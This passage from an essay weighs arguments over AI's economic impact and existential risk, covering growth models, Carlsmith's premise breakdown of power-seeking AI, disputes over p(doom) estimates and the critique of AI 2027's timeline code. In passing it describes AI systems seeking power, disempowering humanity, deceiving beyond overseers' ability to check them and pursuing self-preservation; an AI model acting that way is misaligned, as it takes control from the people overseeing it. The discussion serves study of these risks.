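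The best evidence for weak links comes from computers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) pointed out that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, while US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Since 2000, the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers as tools, but weaker evidence about machines that could take over the tasks around the computer, which is what AI-risk advocates expect.

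### When machines produce ideas

Research is also made up of tasks, and automating them can change the result. In standard growth theory, long-run growth comes from ideas, because anyone can use a new drug design or chip layout without using it up. Finding ideas takes researchers, and as ideas get harder to find, sustaining growth takes more researchers, so the supply of people limits growth.

If AI does the research, the supply of researchers grows with the economy instead of the population. Suppose machines do all the work, so output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the number of machines and *A* is the productivity of each machine, which rises with new ideas. Doubling the machines doubles output even without new ideas, but the larger economy also pays for more research, which raises *A*. Output therefore more than doubles, and each doubling of the economy can take less time than the last. In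 some versions of the model, income becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could do that, but it means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

The objection is that research has weak links too. If *x* and *y* in the formula above are two halves of the research process, machines that finish one half instantly only double its pace. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in an earlier paper on AI and growth that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth. In a 2026 working paper with the same title as his talk, Jones likewise argues that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

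Those steps might also be automated, though. If new ideas let machines take over more of the research, the weak links disappear one after another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. The argument then depends on the speed of automation.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

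Jones and Tonetti combined both forces in one model and calibrated it to the history of automation. In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, and the extra output funds research that improves the machines further.

No statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, each year taking over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. From these estimates and official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

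Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for additional tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have disappeared, so past growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks. But the estimate is fragile. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the machines' yearly lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They mark the paper as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

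They run the model twice to project future growth. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, though this takes more than a century at the historical pace. At the computer industry's pace, income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks.

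They also consider a case in between, where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then depends on the strength of the feedback from automation to ideas and back, which they approximate as

(yearly improvement in people + automation rate/(1−*σ*)) / growth rate.

Growth explodes if this value is above 1. With the historical numbers it is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 0.98, and the full calculation gives 0.95. With the computer industry's numbers it is about 2. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but it would take so long to get there that nobody alive today would notice much. So a model that economists cite against explosive growth comes very close to predicting it, and slightly faster automation would be enough to change the result. The model's prediction that change will be slow is firmer than its prediction that growth won't explode.

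Jones still takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. In the working paper, he warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI can rewire a house. In his talk, Jones also made a rough calculation. US policy values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per person. He thought it easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI safety.

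### Organisations change slowly

Even when a machine can do a task, people have to allow it to and reorganise the work around it. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) bases his argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* mainly on this point. He is optimistic about the technology, and his view of it is roughly the average among people who build it. But he expects government and subsidised sectors, which make up much of the US economy, to adopt AI slowly or use it badly. To persuade a sceptic from the AI world of this, he would have them sit in on a university faculty senate meeting.

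Cowen adds that each success makes the remaining obstacles matter more. If AI found ten times as many good drug candidates, progress would be limited by how fast the regulator could approve them. When people and AI work together, the people soon become the main limit on what the team can do, so a smarter model adds little. He also points out that earlier technologies spread slowly, with electricity taking perhaps forty years, and that US growth has rarely stayed far from 2% for long. Market prices, he notes, do not suggest that traders expect a rapid transformation.

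Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He says that compounding would make the world very different after a few decades, but an extra half point a year for thirty years makes an economy only about 16% larger than it would have been. That fits poorly with his optimism about the technology unless the obstacles are very large. Cowen admits he cannot model why growth has been so steady, so the steadiness is a reason for caution about any forecast far from 2%, but it doesn't explain why AI would leave growth there.

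In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel put the historical objection to Cowen by asking what he would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day be many times faster and replied by talking about bottlenecks. Cowen said he and the farmer would have agreed that it would take a long time. They would have been right for more than three thousand years. But people eventually overcame the bottlenecks, and the farmer could not have used his argument to predict when.

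The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the adoption argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful applications and from diffusion, the spread of those applications through the economy. A laboratory can produce a better method in months, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and diffusion takes longest because people have to change how they work.

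Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor around production lines and trained workers for the new arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Hospitals that experienced this have good reason to test the next tool carefully.

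The slow-adoption argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which write their own rules for internal use and can deploy a new model the day they finish it. Recursive self-improvement needs adoption by only a few such firms, and Narayanan's 2026 essay makes an exception for this kind of discontinuity. The argument is therefore much stronger against sudden change across the economy than against sudden change inside an AI laboratory.

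Adoption could also speed up. AI Frontiers reports that economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expect regulation, liability and licensing to keep AI's contribution low, while Goldman Sachs expects money to flow to whatever works. Unlike steam engines and electric motors, AI can help with its own adoption, for example with paperwork for regulators and with fitting new software into old systems.

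### The technologists' replies

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, gave the most systematic reply in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They identify three drivers of explosive growth. First, AI workers would restore increasing returns, because a larger economy could make more workers as well as more machines. Second, the AI workforce could grow very quickly, since a company can copy a trained system onto new chips, whereas people take two decades to raise and educate. Third, automating a large part of the economy in a short time would produce a surge in output.

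The last driver shows a limit of the weak-link formula, which gives the size of a gain but not how long it takes. A tenfold gain over fifty years means growth of 4.7% a year, which fits the optimistic end of ordinary forecasts. The same gain over ten years means 26% a year. Both sides could agree on the elasticity and on which tasks machines will eventually do, and still expect very different growth over the next decade.

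Erdil and Besiroglu then assessed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI and the possibility of gradual automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. They left open questions about regulation, physical bottlenecks, the speed of automation and the economic value of superhuman ability. Critics of the rapid-change view usually attack a much less cautious position than this.

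GATE, a model Epoch AI built later, quantifies the argument. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, while 30% growth requires automating closer to 50–70% of them. These results also depend on how much the tasks not yet automated hold back the rest of the economy, so the dispute about weak links applies to GATE too.

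Another reply accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but predicts that rapid growth will come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It predicts robots that do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario, in the version of the model he presented in 2026, reaches 13% by then. The prediction about robots rests on the claim that learning software is no longer the main obstacle and that only ordinary hardware engineering remains. If robots turn out to be harder to build, most of the extra growth disappears.

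Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticised the model itself. Dominic Coey was writing on 11 March about the paper's January version, in which Jones and Tonetti estimated that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration. He thought the model reasonable as an account of past growth but saw nothing in it that was particularly about AI. His main objections were these:

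- The calibration uses more than forty years of data and treats its parameters as permanent. AI may make old research easier to combine and new experiments easier to choose, which would change those parameters, and the evidence for this comes from the past three to five years.
- Research in the model improves machines across all tasks at once. Real companies would direct it at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest.
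- AI ideas are no different from other ideas in the model, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research.
- The model has no digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment and could relieve the shortage of human labour.

Coey also doubted that people and machines simply replace each other within a task. If better AI makes people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, growth could be faster than the model allows.

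The March version of the paper partly addresses this criticism with the computer-industry scenario, which shows what happens if machines improve much faster than they used to. But both scenarios use the same elasticity and the same equation for producing ideas, and the model still has no digital workers or research aimed at bottlenecks. Coey acknowledged that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Until someone builds and calibrates a model that includes them, his criticism is a good reason to distrust the slow forecast, but it does little to support any particular fast one.

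### Which of these disagreements data could settle

Several of the disputed quantities can be measured. Surveys already record how far firms in each sector use AI. AI Frontiers suggests watching adoption especially in health care and other regulated sectors. If it keeps accelerating there, institutional barriers are weakening. AI Frontiers also suggests comparing wages. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' and electricians' pay does not, AI is automating only the tasks that Acemoglu calls easy. For research, the telling sign would be scientific output that rises with computing power instead of the number of scientists.

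The rate of automation can also be measured, although nobody has done it well. An annual study of what workers and machines do in a sample of firms could replace Jones and Tonetti's chatbot estimates. Bayesian Investor's forecast that robots will be doing general work in the early 2030s can be checked when that time comes.

The elasticity is harder to establish. Economists can estimate it from past data, and Jones and Tonetti rely on a large literature that puts the related figure for capital and labour below one. But those data come from periods when machines could do only some tasks, and the dispute is about machines that might do nearly all of them. The share of income paid to computing provides a partial check. It should keep falling, as it has since 2000, if computing gets cheaper but does the same tasks, and should rise if machines take over new ones.

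Growth figures may be of little use for judging whether some tasks will always need people, which is the question that matters most for the long run. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether it eventually explodes, settles down or falls to 0.5% a year. Their faster scenario is easier to check because it begins with growth of 4.2% a year, roughly twice the current rate in rich economies.

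## The charge of overconfidence

AI-risk advocates could be right that economists underrate AI and still be too sure that it will end in catastrophe. Critics can accuse them of overconfidence without finding a wrong step in their reasoning, because every step may be plausible and the conclusion still unlikely.

### Six likely steps

If six independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. People in this debate call an argument "conjunctive" if every step has to hold, and "disjunctive" if any one of several would be enough.

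In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the case for AI risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% |
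| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

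The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%.

He was not confident in these numbers. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave him results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The breakdown is more useful for finding out where people disagree than for its final figure. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has confirmed the first two premises can set both at 100%, and the other four then multiply to about 10%.

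### Correlation and other routes

In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, objected to the report's 5% estimate. He pointed out that it amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. He argued that if the disaster was coming, a long and careful study shouldn't leave someone so sure that it wasn't. He suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into stages produces a misleadingly low probability.

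Splitting an argument into many steps can push almost any estimate down. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will end up with at most 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty, whatever the claim is about. To guard against this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

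Steps can also share a cause. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. But people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if those premises came true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. The table shows how much this could matter, and how the result changes if there are several routes to catastrophe. In it, each step has an 80% chance when taken alone.

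| Structure of the argument | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One route, six independent steps | 26% |
| One route, six steps with a shared cause | 52% |
| One route, six steps that all hold or all fail together | 80% |
| Three fully separate routes of six independent steps | 60% |
| Three routes that share five steps and differ only in the last | 33% |

The shared cause in this example is that AI may turn out to be generally hard to control, which has a 70% chance. If it does, each step has a 95% chance of holding. If it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold doubles.

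Other routes add a lot to the risk unless they all depend on the same doubtful steps. Carlsmith agreed that AI could seize power without all six premises being true, for instance if scientists built dangerous systems out of curiosity, so he called his estimate a lower bound. But in the discussion of his draft, he doubted that such routes made up more than half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his estimate.

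Advocates sometimes give a disjunctive argument, in which any one of several reasons is enough, for one step of their case and then treat the whole case as disjunctive. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages that AI has over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that many of them would each be enough for it to quickly outperform humans. This is a good reason to raise the probability of superhuman AI, but the claim that such an AI would seek power needs a separate argument.

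*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) combines the two structures in a chain of conditions for fast catastrophe. A superintelligent system has to exist, have enough knowledge, quickly turn that knowledge into control, and quickly misuse it. The system can meet the knowledge condition either by already knowing enough or by learning the rest quickly. If it has a 50% chance of already knowing enough and, failing that, a 40% chance of learning the rest quickly, the condition has a 70% chance of holding. Having two ways to meet this condition doesn't make the other conditions any more likely.

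Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applies the arithmetic to survival instead of catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and avoiding them requires many things to go right. If survival needs six independent things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Eli Lifland, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, raised a similar concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he thought that asking how a catastrophe might happen, instead of how people might reach lasting safety, could bias estimates of the risk downwards.

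So multiplying the probabilities favours whichever outcome people treat as the default. Carlsmith's default is that things go on as they are unless a series of failures occurs, while Soares's is that they go wrong unless a series of successes occurs. Multiplication can't show which default is right, because that depends on how hard it is to control advanced AI and how well people respond to early failures.

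Counting the routes to disaster is also a poor guide to action, because blocking one may make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways that AI could go badly and notes that some call for opposite remedies. Restricting access to powerful models might prevent some disasters, but it could also help a few people concentrate power, a danger that might call for wider access.

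Some critics distrust long arguments. Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, puts the risk at 2–20% and ignores long lists of claims because every extra detail is another chance to be wrong. One commenter replied that many details only clarify which argument a person is making, so the conclusion can still hold if they are false. Another answered that a short argument may leave its premises unstated, which doesn't make them any likelier. Both are right. The number of claims the conclusion depends on is what matters, and an argument's length in words is a poor guide to it.

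Even people who agree on the steps can disagree about how to average their uncertainty. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated a risk of about 1.6% and thought the true figure was more likely than not to be below 3%. The choice of average can greatly change the result when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose two equally credible experts put a risk at 0.1% and 40%. The ordinary average is about 20%, but the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 2%. A commenter on the essay thought it exaggerated how confident anyone should be that a geometric mean was correct, and Bates accepted that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary average too. Someone who has to act without knowing which expert is right has good reason to use the ordinary average, because the 40% estimate might be correct.

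### Who stays to argue

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, but he thinks people who put it at 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong. He distrusts the way the arguments reached them, because a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has spent as much effort looking for arguments that it isn't.

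Members of his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics. Someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd will usually do something else rather than spend years writing a rebuttal. The people who remain can answer all the common objections, so they feel that they are winning the argument, whether or not they are right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers some support for this account, reporting that scholars have rarely examined scepticism about the risk rigorously, despite its prominence in the media.

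Sempere also suspects social pressure. He noticed that people often raise their estimates after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many advocates live. He thinks that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, true or false. Carlsmith reported a milder version of this problem. He wrote that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about it than most people, and that he found the resulting bias hard to correct.

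Sempere doesn't accept a conclusion merely because he can't immediately refute the argument for it. It took him some time to see why Thomas Aquinas's proofs of God fail. He also mentions the argument that a land value tax causes no economic inefficiency. It seems sound and has persuaded many people, but it may fail once someone has to measure the land's value. He thinks arguments about AI are especially prone to such hidden flaws because many of their concepts predate modern machine learning.

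He therefore separates the probability an argument implies from the probability he ends up with. Suppose an argument implies a 90% risk, but a person is only 60% confident in its concepts and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. That person's overall estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%.

Bensinger replied that the field is old enough for people to have found most of the important arguments on both sides. Even if advocates still put in ten times as much effort, he wrote, the imbalance matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He also thought that stronger social pressure outside the community discouraged belief in AI risk, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. He warned Sempere against a trap in which critics can accuse advocates of filtering the evidence if they publish mostly reasons for alarm, or of not really believing their own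 numbers if they publish as many reasons for hope.

The warning is fair, since suspicion of this kind could give a person an excuse never to change their mind. But Sempere's point holds if people who disagree leave, even if nobody hides evidence.

Field's survey of AI experts suggests that people select themselves on both sides. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the field's ideas. Sixty-three percent of all the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The survey can't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or whether only worried people learn about it. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

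### Whether p(doom) has any basis

Sempere thinks that some estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of them. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor find none in any of the usual sources:

- **Past frequencies.** An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no such reference class, and neither animal extinctions nor the Industrial Revolution can show how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system.
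- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can model the physics of a large one. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how people will govern it.
- **Forecasting skill.** A forecaster who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting an alien landing, and extinction by AI is just as unlike the events on which forecasters have built their records.

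Forecasting skill is especially hard to measure for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

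This is a strong objection to anyone who treats 1% as a measurement, but it is weaker against higher estimates, because larger errors are easier to detect. By the same formula, a forecaster who never gave a probability below 10% could be detected after about ten thousand forecasts. Even then, skill on those questions might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode released about a week after the essay, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't need a past frequency behind it. But they largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to governments using these particular estimates.

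A better reply is that any decision implies a judgement about the risk, even if the person making it refuses to give a number. Carlsmith had made a similar point, writing that our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, and count the catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

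Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One commenter on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The commenter also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" existential risk, which is a confident judgement about something they say nobody can estimate. They discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but set aside the reasons they might understate it because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a defensible view of how governments should justify their policies, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

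Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, also defended the use of probabilities, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that they can inform policy even for rare or unique events. A summary posted under the piece adds that they let others track who predicts AI progress well. This works for milestones such as test results or effects on jobs, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to check.

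Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that neither side had dealt with. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the risk of extinction might be low, but only because people would probably try to deflect it. Similarly, someone may give a low p(doom) because they expect a great deal of safety work, and it would be a mistake to cite that number as a reason not to do the work. An estimate of how much a particular measure changes the risk would be more useful for policy, though no easier to make.

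### Overconfidence without doom

A test by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini suggests that people on all sides are too sure of their predictions about AI. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of them he asked for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten. Carlini (2025) then examined the ranges before the right answers were known.

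Carlini asked readers in his survey what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. They could have answered 0 to 100% to be safe, but many gave narrow ranges that didn't overlap, so at most half of them could be right. He found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and among those who thought it a passing fad. Some estimated that the most valuable AI companies would be worth $300 billion to $500 billion, a range he thought far too narrow.

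The alarmed readers did not stand out as the most certain. When Carlini asked how much harm AI would cause, nearly everyone whose range included a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage also included zero. Readers who thought training a model might cost tens of billions of dollars tended to give wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below a billion. The readers chose to take part and were not a sample of AI-risk advocates, so we can't use the results to judge how confident the advocates are. But the results are evidence against the idea that people who expect dramatic change are unusually prone to overconfidence.

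### Ten per cent and ninety-five per cent

The argument from long chains is a much stronger objection to an estimate of 95% than to one of 10%. Reaching 95% through six steps requires an average of about 99% for each step, while reaching 10% requires only about 68%. Yudkowsky and Soares can shorten the chain because their claim assumes that somebody builds the system. If that settles Carlsmith's first two premises, the other four still have to average almost 99%. Their better defence is that survival is the outcome that needs everything to go right, but they have to show this.

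Doubt about the concepts also takes more from high estimates. The discount that lowered 90% to 56% would lower 10% only to 8%.

A moderate estimate can be poorly founded too. One reader of Sempere's essay wondered why so many people settle on about 5%, and almost nobody on 0.1%, when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The reader suspected that people used 5% to mean "can't rule it out". Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to such estimates, to 95%, and to LeCun's figure of effectively zero.

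But people who put the risk at 10% could be overestimating it by a wide margin and still have a good case for action. Several commenters told Zoellner that even his 2–20% was high enough to make AI a major concern, and one called it "still the most important thing in the world". The $10 billion rule in the earlier example would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.1%. A critic who attacks a 10% estimate would have to show that it is a hundred times too high to defeat the case for the rule.

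## The charge that the reasoning is not scientific

Some critics object more to how AI-risk advocates reach their estimates than to the estimates themselves. They say the advocates lack proper models, skip peer review, make untestable claims, or believe in doom much as other people believe in a religion. Even if all these criticisms are right, they don't show whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

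### Models and publication

In May 2023 Tyler Cowen, the economist who expects institutions to adopt AI slowly, discussed AI risk on the podcast EconTalk, and he announced the interview in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. He concluded that after twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done". *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes his comparison with COVID and climate change. Researchers in those fields publish models, so anyone can dispute the assumptions and compare the results with data. Cowen invited the advocates to publish models too.

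Advocates answered that several models already existed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. It then estimated when someone could afford that much. Tom Davidson's take-off model simulated how investment and the automation of AI research would reinforce each other, and how long AI would take to go from handling 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls Cotra's report "incredibly prescient" in many ways, because it predicted the AI boom.

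Both models cover the arrival of powerful AI and its effect on the economy, but not the end of the world, which Cowen had asked about. Carlsmith's list of six premises came closest to what he wanted. It has a clear structure, but its probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements. One reader of the forum post built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much worse aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

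He was right, and his answer shows why a model alone is not enough. Anyone can write equations that end in collapse, but people trust a climate model because its builders have compared it with the climate. Another commenter thought any mathematical model of AI risk would be a "pretense of knowledge" at this stage, since nobody knows what goals an advanced AI would have. Cowen's own growth forecast was also a guess.

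Cowen later asked advocates for predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic. Some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, had paid off well. This lends some support to their views on AI's importance, but it is not evidence about extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

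### The errors in AI 2027's timeline model

*AI 2027* partly met Cowen's demand, because it came with five research appendices and the code for its simulations. In June 2025 titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, examined one of those appendices line by line in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The appendix forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a person.

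The simpler of its two methods used METR's record of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In 2025 the best system succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. The forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40% to a curve on which this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

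4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The curve fits an infinite number of doublings into 45 months, so it reaches infinity before 2030 wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. On the curve, those 36 extra doublings would take 44 months, and all the remaining doublings would take one more month.

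As titotal acknowledged, a formula can break down at extreme values and still be useful for a few years. The more serious problem was that the forecasters gave little reason for choosing this formula. One of their arguments for acceleration even counted against it. They noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. But if older models waited longer for release, they had reached their abilities earlier than their release dates suggest, so the improvement since then took longer than it appears.

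The critique found other faults:

- The alternative curve, which the forecasters called "exponential", also accelerated, because the code added a speed-up for AI's help with research. When titotal ran the speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at only 3–30%.
- A graph that members of the team shared as the *AI 2027* prediction did not come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction for each doubling, while the model used 10%.
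- The forecasters' preferred method seemed to begin with a curve fitted to AI scores on a set of research tasks. The code never used that curve, and the forecasters entered their own dates instead. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but apologised after finding the dates in one of the appendix's tables.

Titotal showed that METR's record, which contained only eleven data points, supported very different forecasts. Two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached tasks a few months long. Six different interpretations of the data led to forecasts for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. Titotal endorsed none of them and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

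Cowen quoted titotal's critique in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). He had long argued that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he called the episode a vindication. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thanked titotal and accepted several corrections, but thought Cowen's conclusion absurd. He wrote of the critique, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He added that more uncertainty about the model's inputs should make both very early and very late dates more likely, and that people still have to make decisions while they wait for a better forecast.

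Public criticism worked here, but partly by luck. The team had said that hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, though some saw only parts of it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes exploring the code and turning off the accelerating curve because it looked suspicious, but its writer did not discover how strange the curve was. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight says that forming a technical opinion worth caring about would take at least a couple of weeks. The site had nearly a million visitors in its first weeks, and few of them can have spent that long. Even titotal had planned to ignore the forecast, and examined it because it kept spreading. A less popular piece with the same mistakes might never have attracted such a critic, whereas a journal sends a paper to referees before anyone knows whether it will be popular.

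The episode gives less support to Cowen's other demand, for formal modelling, because the code and graphs made the forecasters' guesses look like the results of a calculation. But the public code also let people find the errors, and an essay full of hunches would have been much harder to refute.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped the argument about release dates, promised to explain the model more clearly and paid titotal $500. They still thought it was right to use judgement where there was no data, and called theirs the "least bad" model available. Lifland wrote that without the built-in acceleration, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower, but still above 10%. He first expected the corrections to have no significant effect on the median date, then added that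 they might.

By then Lifland had already revised the model, which moved his median to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method. The AI Futures Project replaced it in December 2025. The new model gave later dates for automated coding, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up before full automation. titotal had run the old model's version of that speed-up backwards. Some newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

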